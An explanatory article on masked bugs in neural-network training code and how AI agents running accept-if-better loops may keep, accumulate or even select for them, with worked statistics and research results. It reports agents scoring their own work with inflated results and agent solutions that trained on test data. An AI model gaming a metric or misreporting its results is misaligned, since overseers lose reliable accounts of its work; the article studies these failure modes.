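# Masked training bugs when AI agents tune machine-learning pipelines by metrics

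## Training code, masked bugs and loops that keep whatever scores better

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and a training run executes a program that sets them. The program draws a small batch of examples from a dataset, computes the network's outputs and calculates the loss, which measures how far those outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. A component called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust each parameter slightly and lower the loss. A run repeats these steps thousands or millions of times. Because a network can memorize its training examples, developers also compute a validation score on examples they hold back from training. They compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with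 a fixed scoring method.

The training pipeline is all the code that turns data into a trained model: data loading, the model, the loss, the optimizer, the schedule that varies settings during the run, and evaluation. Like any software, it contains mistakes, but here a mistake may not show in the results. For example, a training program with a wrong sign in its image-shifting code may still produce a model that classifies photographs about as well as one from a correct program. Nobody knows beforehand what score the correct program would reach, so there is no obvious reason to look for a mistake.

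During 2026, AI agents took on a growing share of the editing of training code. These agents are language models that write and run code over many steps without a person approving each one. Some work in an accept-if-better loop, in which the agent edits the code, runs it, and keeps the edit if a chosen metric improves. Such a loop may keep more of these hidden mistakes than human developers do. It may sometimes even select for them, and they may build up over hundreds of revisions.

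### What counts as a masked bug

A masked bug is a place where training code departs from what its developers intend but changes the metrics they watch by no more than seed noise. Seed noise is the spread in scores between runs of identical code that differ only in random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Let μ be the average score of the pipeline as written, μ* the average score of the pipeline as intended, and σ the standard deviation of scores between seeds. The bug is masked when |μ − μ*| is no larger than about σ, though the exact threshold is a convention.

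Enough repeated runs would expose almost any such gap. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). A defect that worsens the average by half of σ therefore reaches two standard errors only at n = 32, and few teams would pay for 64 training runs to check one line of code. The definition also depends on what people monitor. A developer who logs gradient sizes may notice a fault that a colleague who looks only at the loss will miss.

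Software engineering has an older, broader term, "silent bug". *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a bug that produces wrong computation or behavior without a crash, a hang or an error message. Masked bugs are the silent bugs that also leave the numbers looking normal, whereas other silent bugs can visibly ruin the loss curve. Two familiar candidates are the gradient-accumulation bug of 2024, where training libraries averaged over batches of unequal length as if they were equal, and the NumPy seeding bug, where parallel data loaders repeated each other's random distortions.

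Several other problems lie close by, and they differ in whose intention the code fulfils and in what happens to the score.

| Problem | Does the code do what its author intends? | Effect on the watched score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked bug | No | Within seed noise |
| Crash | No | The run stops, so there is none |
| Poor hyperparameter (a setting that the developer picks, such as the learning rate) | Yes, but another value would work better | Any size |
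| Leakage (information from the evaluation reaches the model or the training code) | Usually no | Rises without real improvement |
| Deliberate metric gaming | Yes, against the wishes of whoever set the task | Rises without real improvement |

A line of code that puts test examples in the training data is leakage if it does so by accident and gaming if someone wrote it to raise the score. A leak is also a masked bug if its effect on the score is within seed noise.

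The definition of a masked bug depends on intent, which is its weak point. Consider weight decay, a common regularizer that discourages a network from memorizing its training data by shrinking every parameter a little at each step. Suppose a pipeline trains without it, and adding it would improve the validation score by less than the seed noise. If the configuration file sets weight decay to 0.1 but the code never passes the value to the optimizer, the omission is a masked bug. If nobody thought of weight decay, the code does what its developers intended, and the design is just not the best one. The omission is harder to classify when a team tries to reproduce a published recipe and overlooks the line about weight decay. No one on the team intended that setting, but they did intend to follow the recipe, so the omission counts as a bug against that goal.

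Code is best judged against an intention that someone can recover from something other than the code, such as a configuration file, a comment, a commit message or a paper. No automatic check can replace this. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes the same point about library functions, where the correct output depends on the function's meaning, the input data and the context of the call, so no universal test catches every silent bug. If an agent writes in a commit message that it added weight decay, but the optimizer never receives it, the code has a bug on any reading. If an agent edits without stating a purpose, the code can be compared only with the general instruction to lower the loss, which leaves very little that would count as a bug. A count of masked bugs in that agent's code will therefore be low partly because nobody wrote down what the code was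 for.

### Why networks absorb defects

Training adjusts parameters to lower the loss computed by the code as written, including any bugs. Many bugs only change the problem into a similar one with an equally good solution. Suppose a bug doubles a layer's input from x to 2x. The layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and W(2x) = (2W)x, so halving the weights makes the network compute exactly what the correct one would. Training can usually find these smaller weights.

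Redundancy also helps mask bugs. Large networks have more parameters than most tasks require, and in most modern designs each layer adds its output to a copy of its input. If a defect makes one layer out of thirty output zeros, the copy still passes through, and during training the other layers learn to do some of the broken layer's work. The network performs worse, but the drop can be smaller than the difference between two runs that differ only in their random seed.

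Other defects add noise, which developers often do on purpose. Dropout, a standard regularizer, sets random internal values to zero during training so that the network does not depend on any single one. A bug that corrupts some of the inputs can accidentally have a similar effect.

Even wrong labels can do little harm if the errors are random. In a task with ten classes, a bug might replace a random 20 percent of the labels with random draws from the ten. Inputs of a given class would still carry the right label 82 percent of the time and each wrong label 2 percent of the time, so a network that learns these proportions ranks the right class first. With plenty of data, its accuracy on clean validation examples hardly changes, although its training loss rises. With little data, the network memorizes the wrong labels and its accuracy falls. If the bug instead swaps the labels for cats and dogs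 every time, more data doesn't help, because the network learns the swap as a pattern.

Some optimizers rescale the gradient before using it, and we can calculate exactly how much of an error the rescaling cancels.

### A worked case: a stray constant under Adam

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented in 2015, is among the most widely used optimizers. For each parameter θ it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

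mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for the start, which gives m̂ and v̂. The update is then

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant, by default 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Now let a bug multiply every gradient by a positive constant c. The first average is linear in the gradient, so m̂ becomes c·m̂. The second involves the square, so v̂ becomes c²·v̂ and its root c·√v̂. The step turns into

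α · c·m̂ₜ / (c·√v̂ₜ + ε) = α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε/c)

The constant cancels out of the numerator, and its only effect on the denominator is to change ε to ε/c. If ε were zero, the first step would be identical to the correct one, so the resulting parameters and the next gradient would be too, and so on to the end of the run.

With the real ε, the difference is usually slight. Suppose c = 1/8, as when code running on eight processors divides the gradient by the number of processors one time too many. The step for a parameter whose gradient stays near 10⁻⁴ shrinks by about 0.07 percent. But if the gradient is only about 10⁻⁸, the step falls from α/2 to α/9. The bug is most likely to affect parameters that rarely get a signal, such as those for uncommon words.

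Gradient clipping is the other way c can still affect training. To limit sudden spikes, many pipelines shrink any gradient whose overall length exceeds a threshold τ. Clipping c·g at τ gives the same result as clipping g at τ/c and then multiplying by c. With c = 1/8 and τ = 1, a gradient g is therefore clipped only if its length exceeds 8. This makes no difference on a smooth run, but it may determine whether an unstable run fails.

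The factor c cancels only if it is positive, stays constant over time and multiplies the whole gradient, including any penalty terms. Very small gradients must also not round to zero in low-precision arithmetic. A negative c flips the sign of m̂ but not of v̂, which sends the parameters uphill, and anyone would notice that within minutes. Under plain gradient descent, where the step is α·g, c = 1/8 would cut the learning rate by a factor of eight and probably show in the loss. So whether this bug is masked depends on the optimizer, which is a different part of the pipeline. With Adam, the logged gradients would still be an eighth of their proper size, but a reader would need to know the proper size to notice.

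### What studies of silent and injected bugs found

The most direct evidence of how often defects behave like this comes from researchers who planted bugs on purpose. For *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, in the early 2020s, Jia, Zhong and colleagues took a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, in three implementations built on the libraries Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. A tool made small changes to lines the program executed, either in the application or in the library beneath it. It changed a plus to a minus, flipped a comparison, turned True into False or raised a number by one. This produced 1,832 buggy versions.

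Of the 1,832 buggy versions, 727 crashed and four hung. The other 1,101, or 60 percent, ran to the end and produced output in the normal format, with a median accuracy close to that of clean code. Fifty had unusually low accuracy for their group, and ten had unusually high accuracy. On Theano and TensorFlow, the accuracies of buggy and clean versions did not differ significantly. On Keras, they differed significantly until the researchers removed five versions with impossible values, including one with a recorded accuracy of 884,543.

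Jia and colleagues compared the buggy versions as a group with the clean runs. This shows that the average surviving bug did little harm, but it does not show how many individual bugs had effects within noise, so it does not mean that 60 percent of bugs were masked. They also ran each buggy version only once. Some of the changes made no difference to the computation under the settings used and would matter only if those settings changed. The network was also tiny by today's standards.

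One of the unusually good versions had a bug that reversed a check for a stored value, and it scored better than most clean runs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers ran it ten more times. Both branches of the check returned the same empty result, and the first score had been luck. A loop that ran each edit once and kept the improvements would have kept this bug.

Studies of real bugs start with reports from users. Tambon and colleagues went through 1,168 closed issues about Keras and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. Wrong calculations made up 30 percent, wrong parameter settings 21 percent, misleading messages 19 percent and faults in saving or reloading a model 13 percent. Many were serious. In one, a toy model's accuracy dropped from 100 percent to 50 percent after the user saved and reloaded it. In another, the optimizer kept changing a parameter after the user set the learning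 rate to zero.

In a third case, the gradients were correct and only the reported loss was wrong. Keras averaged batch losses without weighting them by batch size, so a batch of two examples with mean loss 10 and a batch of one example with loss 9 gave 9.5 instead of 9.67. In a loop that compared edits by this loss, an edit that changed the batch size could change the score even if the model had not improved.

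In *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* (2024), Hong, Sun and colleagues studied bugs in programs that use deep-learning libraries, rather than in the libraries themselves. They used a language model and a manual check to extract 365 silent bugs from 14,523 posts on the forum of PyTorch, the most widely used of these libraries. About 80 percent of the bugs produced abnormal outputs, most often a loss or accuracy that behaved strangely during training, so these were not masked.

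That figure is weak evidence of how common masked bugs are, though. Someone had to notice a bug before it could reach a forum, so the collections leave out bugs that nobody noticed, which Jia and colleagues call survival bias. Both studies also kept only cases with a known solution. Hong and colleagues describe how a bug can mislead even people who notice something is wrong. A PyTorch program has to clear the old gradients before each step, and if that call is missing, they accumulate and results suffer. A developer who responds by improving the dataset may see better results and conclude that the data had been the problem.

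Professional code for very large models has silent bugs too. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for checking training that runs across many processors. The tool caught all 11 known silent bugs reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large language models. It also found three more in the latest stable releases, which NVIDIA confirmed. These results show that such bugs reach released versions of heavily used software, but not what share of them leave the loss looking normal.

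*torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing a model before training begins, classifies 27 silent bugs by location. The bugs come from two earlier collections, one of them released with the training checker TrainCheck. Such a tool could detect only six of them. The other 21 were in the code around the model, including a running loss that the program never reset, inputs and labels shuffled independently, and data lost in transfer between processors. The sample is small, but it suggests that inspecting the network alone would miss most silent bugs.

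### The accept-if-better loop

An agent can also edit the training loop and the optimizer in autoresearch, a small public project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. The project is a convenient model of the whole class because it fits in three files. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*, which follows the code as of 28 March 2026, the agent edits only train.py, which contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop. A second file, prepare.py, downloads and prepares the text and computes the score. It stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable. The agent also may not install new software. The third file, program.md, contains instructions in ordinary English that the human writes and revises.

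Karpathy describes the cycle in *AutoResearch Explorer*. The agent reads the files, forms a hypothesis, perhaps about a different architecture or a higher learning rate, and edits train.py to test it. Training then runs for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor, and prepare.py's evaluation returns one number. If the number has improved, the agent keeps the edit, and the next edit has to beat the new score. Otherwise the agent reverts to the old code. The cycle allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. In a progress chart that Garry's List reproduced, the agent kept 15 of 83 edits.

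The in-loop metric is the score that the loop optimizes and uses to accept or reject edits. Here it is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicted the actual one. Different models split text into pieces of different lengths, so their losses per piece aren't comparable. Dividing the total loss, in bits, by the number of bytes of text makes them comparable. For example, a model with a loss of 4 bits per piece, on pieces that average 4 bytes, scores 1.0.

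Some of these choices guard against obvious problems. The agent cannot rewrite the evaluation, which rules out the crudest form of metric gaming. The equal time budget stops it from winning through longer training, although it also makes speed part of the score. Under program.md, the agent should also prefer the version with less code when scores are about equal, and should not add much complexity for a very small gain. Autoresearch therefore goes slightly beyond metric-only acceptance, in which an edit is judged by its score alone. But the extra criterion concerns only the amount of code, and no step in the cycle checks whether the edit does what the agent intended.

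Published figures do not measure how widely such loops were used by the end of 2026, so their spread is hard to judge. The Decoder reports that AI tools, including agents, generated 75 percent of new code at Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, with some components partly automated and humans still involved.

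Other statements from the companies point to a larger role. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic gave in September. By 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is in slight tension with the October report, though saying that something contributes to progress is different from saying that it has measurably accelerated it.

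None of these numbers measures how many edits entered a pipeline based on a score alone. At Google, human developers reviewed the generated code and could at least question a change, but that doesn't show how often they did.

### The argument that loops will hold more masked bugs

The case for concern has four premises.

1. Neural networks absorb many defects, so that the scores people watch barely change.
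2. A metric-only acceptance rule cannot separate an edit that contains such a defect from one that does not.
3. People have a further detector, the urge to explain surprises. A developer who sees a loss fall too fast, or a change that should have mattered and made no difference, tends to want to know why, and the search for a reason turns up bugs that the score did not reveal.
4. Agents in accept-if-better loops lack this detector. They record the result and go on to the next edit.

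The conclusion is that agent-run pipelines will hold more masked bugs than pipelines that people run.

The second premise is close to true by definition, since a masked bug is one whose effect lies within noise. Cases like Adam demonstrate the first exactly, and the injected bugs give it fair support, though the network tested was small. The argument depends on the third and fourth, which are claims about behavior. Jia and colleagues give some reason to doubt the third. They observe that researchers often tune parameters blindly when results disappoint and are satisfied when results beat earlier ones, which amounts to an accept-if-better loop run by a person. The fourth may hold for a particular set of instructions but not for agents in general, since someone could add an instruction to program.md to investigate every surprise.

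Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion, because the number of masked bugs in a pipeline depends on how many enter as well as how many someone catches. In an invented example, a developer who keeps five edits a week, puts a masked bug into one in ten and later catches half of them adds 0.25 bugs a week. A loop that keeps 15 edits a night, puts a masked bug into one in fifty and catches none adds 0.3 bugs a night. The loop adds fewer masked bugs per edit but accumulates them faster. "More masked bugs" can mean more per edit or more over a given time, and evidence for one need not support the other.

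People who argue that the loop lets defects through often also claim that it selects for some of them, because a defect that raises the in-loop metric wins against correct code. This stronger claim does not follow from the first. Leakage would raise the metric, and so might a bug that skips some work and fits more training steps into five minutes. A held-out metric, meaning a score on data or tasks that the loop does not optimize, could expose some of these cases, since the improvement might not carry over to it.

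The second is accumulation, the claim that masked bugs keep increasing with each revision because defects enter faster than they are removed. Compensation would make this worse, because if later edits adjust other settings to suit a defect, repairing the defect alone lowers the score and the loop rejects the repair. Selection and accumulation can each occur without the other. A loop could accumulate defects it never selected for because nothing removes them, or it could select for a few defects that a later edit happens to delete.

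## What an accept-if-better rule lets through

Keeping or reverting an edit is a small statistical test, so the second premise has a numerical form. Let d be the edit's true effect on the average score, with positive values meaning improvement, and let s be the seed noise of a single run. The loop trains each version n times and keeps the edit if its average beats the incumbent's by more than a threshold t. (The incumbent is the best version so far.) With the standard error from the earlier calculation, now written s√(2/n), and roughly normal noise, the chance of acceptance is

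Φ((d − t) / (s√(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With t = 0, any measured gain is enough, and the chances are as follows.

| True effect of the edit | 1 run per version | 5 runs per version | 32 runs per version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs s | 24% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Costs half of s | 36% | 21% | 2% |
| Costs a tenth of s | 47% | 44% | 34% |
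| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gains half of s | 64% | 79% | 98% |

So the rule filters out masked bugs, but only weakly. A defect that worsens the metric by half of s passes about 36 percent of the time with one run per version and about 21 percent with five. One that worsens it by a tenth of s passes nearly as often as an edit that does nothing, and even 32 runs per version don't change that much. Running each version five times would also cut Karpathy's loop from about 100 edits a night to about ten.

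A higher threshold keeps out more defects but also more improvements. With t = s and one run per version, the half-s defect passes 14 percent of the time and a half-s improvement passes 36 percent. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a loop at Meta that used a threshold while editing a model that ranks search suggestions. A candidate had to beat a control run from the same round by roughly the average difference between past control runs. If that means the average absolute gap between identical runs, about 21 percent of edits with no effect would still pass. The loop accepted 325 of 1,097 candidates, or 30 percent. Some of the steps in the final model moved the objective the wrong way, which could be due to noise or to edits that worked alone but not together.

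Noise of this kind also appears in published comparisons. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new language-model design with a standard one at 191 million parameters, using three seeds. The differences in validation loss were −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064, where negative values favor the new design. A loop that ran only one seed would have kept the design under the first or third seed and discarded it under the second. The standard model's loss differed by 0.0090 between two of the seeds, more than any of the three differences between designs. Both designs used the same seed in each comparison, so some of the seed's effect probably cancelled. If scores from the same seed have correlation ρ, the standard error falls to s√(2(1 − ρ)/n). A loop can get this reduction by fixing the seed, but its comparisons then test only whether an edit helps under that seed.

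The filter also gets weaker as a run goes on, because the remaining improvements get smaller while s stays about the same. *Rehearse* (2026) analyzes logs of agents optimizing machine-learning code and finds that the mean gain from successful edits fell from 3.6 percent in the first two iterations to 0.3 percent from the sixth onward. Late edits can be as small as raising a warmup period from 200 steps to 220, and in *Beneath the Diff* (2026) many such edits shifted the in-loop loss slightly without changing held-out measures. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examines, almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline, so choosing between them required an audit.

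### When the incumbent keeps a lucky score

The formula assumes that the loop reruns the incumbent for each comparison. Many loops instead reuse the score from when the incumbent was accepted. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls these options re-evaluation and single-evaluation.

A stored score tends to be too high, because the incumbent won partly by luck. Suppose it lies e above the incumbent's true average. Only the candidate's noise is now fresh, and the chance of acceptance becomes

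Φ((d − t − e) / (s/√n))

With one run, t = 0 and e = s, the half-s defect passes 7 percent of the time instead of 36, but a half-s improvement also passes less often, 31 percent of the time instead of 64. The lucky score acts as a hidden threshold that rises whenever a luckier candidate is accepted.

Edits with no effect show how strong this is. If the loop re-runs the incumbent, half of them pass. If it stores the incumbent's score instead, the k-th edit passes only if it beats all k earlier scores, including the baseline's, which has probability 1/(k + 1). Over 100 edits, the expected number of acceptances is about 4, compared with 50 when the incumbent is re-run. Karpathy's chart shows 15 acceptances out of 83, well above the 4 or so expected from luck alone.

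The same calculation makes some other counts less impressive. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite a research agent's code and kept the version with the best grade so far. One run accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and two other runs accepted two and four. If all the rewrites had been equally good, chance alone would have led to about four acceptances per run. Better evidence of progress is that the final agent beat the starting one on four benchmarks outside the loop.

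Theorists disagree about whether it is safer to keep the incumbent's stored score or to re-run it. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods can do much better with stored scores. Re-running adds another source of error, because an unlucky re-run can make a good incumbent look bad and let a worse candidate replace it. Near the optimum most changes are for the worse, so this happens often. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) warns that with stored scores, a search can get stuck for a long time behind an overrated incumbent.

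The case for stored scores assumes that a solution which truly deserves the inflated score is only a few changes away, so the search soon finds it. That assumption may fail when the score came from a lucky seed, because there may be no available edit that improves the score by 2s. For training code, a stored score probably does keep masked bugs out, because it rejects nearly every change with a small effect. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that checks for luck directly, by measuring seed noise first and re-running its best result on new seeds before crediting it.

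### Other ways in

A masked bug in the starting code can get past the rule without luck, because the loop never tests that code against a correct version. The starting code's score, bugs included, becomes the first baseline. The same bugs are on both sides of every later comparison, so their effects mostly cancel out of the difference.

A bug can also get through as a bundled defect, in the same edit as a useful change. Suppose a new learning-rate schedule improves the metric by 1.5s, but the agent makes a coding mistake that worsens it by 0.5s. The edit still gains s overall, and with one fresh run per version it passes 76 percent of the time. Without the mistake, it would pass 86 percent of the time. The mistake alone would pass 36 percent of the time, so bundling it with the new schedule more than doubles its chance of being accepted.

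Li and colleagues allowed only one coherent change per candidate, to avoid confusing the effects of several ideas. But this doesn't separate the effect of an idea from the effect of a mistake in its code, because both arrive in the same edit. The problem is larger when each candidate rewrites a whole program and the loop grades it with one number, as in the work of Srikanth and colleagues. Each accepted rewrite then becomes the code that the next one edits.

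Finally, a bug can get through when the rule keeps ties. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) built a tool that shows coding agents which tests an edit might break, then had an agent improve the tool in a loop inspired by Karpathy's. After each change, the loop ran the project's unit tests and measured how many of ten software issues a coding agent could resolve with the tool. The loop saved the result as the new best version if the resolution rate rose and rolled the change back if the rate fell. If the rate stayed the same, the loop kept the change "to allow exploration".

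With ten issues, the resolution rate moves in steps of ten percentage points, so ties are common. A defect that spoils one issue in twenty would affect none of the ten about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and if nothing else changed, the loop would keep it. In the twelfth iteration, the agent changed how the tool matches tests to files. The resolution rate stayed at 60 percent and the share of issues with any patch stayed at 70 percent, and the loop kept the change. Nothing suggests the change was a defect, but the scores gave no evidence that it helped.

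Two features of the loop limit the damage. The unit tests catch some errors that the score misses. In the published algorithm, an edit that only ties the best score doesn't replace the stored best version, so if a later edit lowers the score, the rollback removes both edits.

Exact ties are rare when the metric is a validation loss with many decimal places, but Karpathy's preference for less code at about equal scores has a similar effect. An agent could delete a safeguard against a rare failure that never occurs in a five-minute run. It could also repair the pipeline by deleting a faulty component that was doing nothing.

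### The missing reward for repair

If a bug worsens the metric by half of s, repairing it improves the metric by the same amount. Under the formula, with fresh runs and t = 0, the repair passes 64 percent of the time and the change that introduces the bug passes 36 percent of the time. If agents proposed repairs as often as they introduced bugs, the rule would slowly remove bugs from the code.

The imbalance comes from the edits that agents propose. Agents introduce defects as by-products of edits they make for other reasons, so they keep introducing them as long as they keep editing. Repairing a bug requires someone to look for it, and fixing a masked bug by definition brings no measurable gain, so an agent trying to improve its score will do better to try another learning rate.

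A stored score makes this worse. After 100 edits with no effect, it would be about 2.5s above the true average, and the half-s repair would pass about 2 percent of the time. Some repairs can pass only by luck. For example, removing the stray constant under Adam barely changes the training run, so the score with the same seed is nearly identical. The loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) commits a change only if it improves on the current champion, and otherwise reverts it. That rule would undo a correct repair that left the score unchanged and restore the bug.

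The rejection can also discourage later attempts. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), an agent revises models of human behavior, and the loop accepts a revision only if it improves on the best loss so far. The prompt instructs the agent to treat the record of accepted and rejected attempts as ground truth about which advice helped, and to build on the advice that led to acceptance. Li and colleagues put rejected ideas on a "What Didn't Work" list, which the agent reads before proposing new ones. Both records prevent wasted experiments when the rejected idea was bad, but they also list a repair that failed to raise the score as something not to repeat.

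Unlike an accept-if-better rule, a human reviewer can in principle approve a repair because the new line matches the configuration file or the paper, even if the score hasn't moved. There is some evidence that reviewers look beyond automatic checks. Alonso and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, often because of code quality or because the patch broke something else. However, the projects were general software libraries, and the study didn't measure how often reviewers catch masked bugs in training code.

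In practice the difference may be small. At the end of the search, an engineer at Meta reviewed the accumulated changes for coherence, which is much harder than checking one edit at a time. People also have little incentive to repair a bug that doesn't hurt the score, since the repair may require re-running old baselines and yields no result to report. A reviewer can accept such a repair, but someone still has to propose it.

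### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

The most careful test of these acceptance rules used loops that edit prompts rather than training code. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 generations, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then measured the true effect of the changes on 600 questions that the loop never used.

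Here the noise comes mostly from the small number of questions. The measured difference between two instructions typically has a standard error of 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 questions, and 1 to 3 points with 256. Also, after the first generation, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's gain, an effect called the winner's curse. The expected overstatement, compared with performance on fresh questions, is (1 − r)·w·κ, where w is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. With four candidates, κ is about 1.03, so if w is 6 points and r is 0.25, the winner looks on average about 4.6 points better than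 it is.

The bias is larger among accepted candidates. An edit whose true effect is a loss of one standard error passes a zero threshold about 16 percent of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages about half a standard error, so it looks like a modest success in the log.

Hu and Tang then fixed five predictions in writing before starting a larger study, with eight seeds per condition. They compared greedy acceptance, which keeps any measured gain, with three stricter rules:

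- a McNemar test, a standard significance test for paired right and wrong answers;
- select-then-confirm, which picks a winner on half of the questions and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half;
- a calibrated gate, which discounts each measured gain using a pilot study of how good proposals usually are.

| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy loops gain more real accuracy with 256 questions than with 16 | Held on TREC (24.2 points against 13.7 for the smaller model, 20.4 against 14.0 for the larger), but not on GSM8K |
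| The loop's own score overstates accuracy less with 256 questions | Largely held: the excess fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, though the drop on Banking77 narrowly missed significance |
| Greedy acceptance with 16 questions makes Banking77 worse | Failed: the loss was 0.6 ± 0.7 points |
| The calibrated gate beats greedy acceptance with 16 questions | Failed: it ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower |
| Select-then-confirm beats greedy acceptance with 16 questions | Failed: it ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower |

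The McNemar test did even worse on TREC, giving up 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, because it accepted almost nothing.

It is surprising that the stricter rules failed, because they had helped when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, greedy acceptance kept a rewrite in 44 percent of decisions and the calibrated gate in 8 percent. But the gate kept fewer harmful rewrites only because it kept fewer rewrites overall. Of the rewrites kept, 58 percent were harmful under greedy acceptance and 59 percent under the gate.

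Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance becomes stricter on its own over a complete run. The loop reuses its questions, so an incumbent that scored well on them by luck stays hard to beat, which they call lock-in. In an exploratory test on TREC with 64 questions, they drew new questions every generation to remove this effect. The loop then accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, the harmful share rose from 25 to 39 percent, and the final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This fits the calculation for stored scores, but the test had only three seeds and the difference in harmful shares was not significant. Lock-in may also have blocked some real improvements. Late in the runs, 14 percent of candidates had small positive effects on the 600 questions and the loop accepted almost none of them, though effects that small could be noise.

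Across the four combinations of model and task in the main study, greedy loops that evaluated rewrites on 16 questions accepted 69, of which 19 (28 percent) were harmful. With 256 questions, they accepted 150, of which 49 (33 percent) were harmful. The share of accepted rewrites that lost at least 1.8 points was 19 percent with 16 questions and 11 percent with 256. The larger evaluation therefore reduced the share of large losses but not of small ones. Some of the small losses may not be real, since the estimates from the 600 questions are off by 1.5 to 2 points.

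Hu and Tang studied harmful instructions, not bugs in code. The same selection arithmetic applies to both, but the share of bad proposals could be very different when an agent edits a training program.

### What a more reliable score fixes

The loop in that study computed its score correctly, but many agents also write their own evaluation code, which adds a different kind of error. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested how much these errors matter, using a research agent built mainly at Meta. The agent worked for up to 72 hours on each of 30 past data-science competitions, evolving a pool of solutions rather than a single current best.

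The Hidden Consistent Evaluation protocol splits the labeled data once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80 percent. Another 10 percent provides the score that guides the search, and the last 10 percent is used only to choose the final solution. The agent never sees the labels of these two smaller parts. A separate program computes the scores in its own environment, so the agent cannot report a score itself.

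The researchers also ran the agent without the protocol, letting it choose its own validation data and report its own results. They measured performance as percentile rank, or where a solution would have ranked among the human competitors. Agents that scored themselves averaged 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of search did not improve the average. With the protocol, the averages were 71.8 and 76.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a benefit of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the averages in their results table differ by slightly more, 15.0 and 19.7.

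Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy evaluation caused the stagnation. Earlier studies had reported similar stagnation and attributed it to the search overfitting its validation data. If that had happened here, solutions chosen by their validation score should have done worse on the test data over time, but they kept improving. Choosing the final solution with the untouched 10 percent also made little difference, though it should have helped a lot if the search score had been badly overfitted.

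This is good evidence against memorization in runs of this length, though the researchers expect that memorization could become a problem with more computing power. It is less clear which part of the protocol helped, because the comparison changed the data splits, the hidden labels and the scoring program at once. "Noise" here covers both lucky splits and broken evaluation code, such as a bug that reported a perfect loss of zero whatever the model predicted.

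The protocol, which hides the labels, makes the score reliable, but a pipeline with a masked bug still scores within noise of a correct one. The score also leaves out anything nobody chose to measure. Meta's final ranking model raised search volume by 0.23 percent in a live test, but it also made the page slower to appear, a delay that the agent's objective did not include.

Reading the code can uncover problems that the score doesn't show. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agent on 20 tasks from recent research papers, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they checked the code for those 11 by hand, they found no problems in six, but the other five had an unfair advantage, such as training on test data or using a model that had probably already seen the answers.

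## When the rule favours a defect over correct code

An accept-if-better rule tends to accept a defect that raises the score and reject the edit that removes it, whereas a defect that worsens the score gets through only by chance. With one fresh run per version and no threshold, the rule accepts a defect that gains 2s 92 percent of the time and accepts its repair 8 percent of the time. With five runs per version, which helps keep out defects that worsen the score, it accepts the 2s defect 99.9 percent of the time and almost never accepts the repair.

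Such a defect has a larger effect than seed noise, so it is not strictly a masked bug. It still goes unnoticed because the loop is meant to raise the score, and nobody is surprised when it does.

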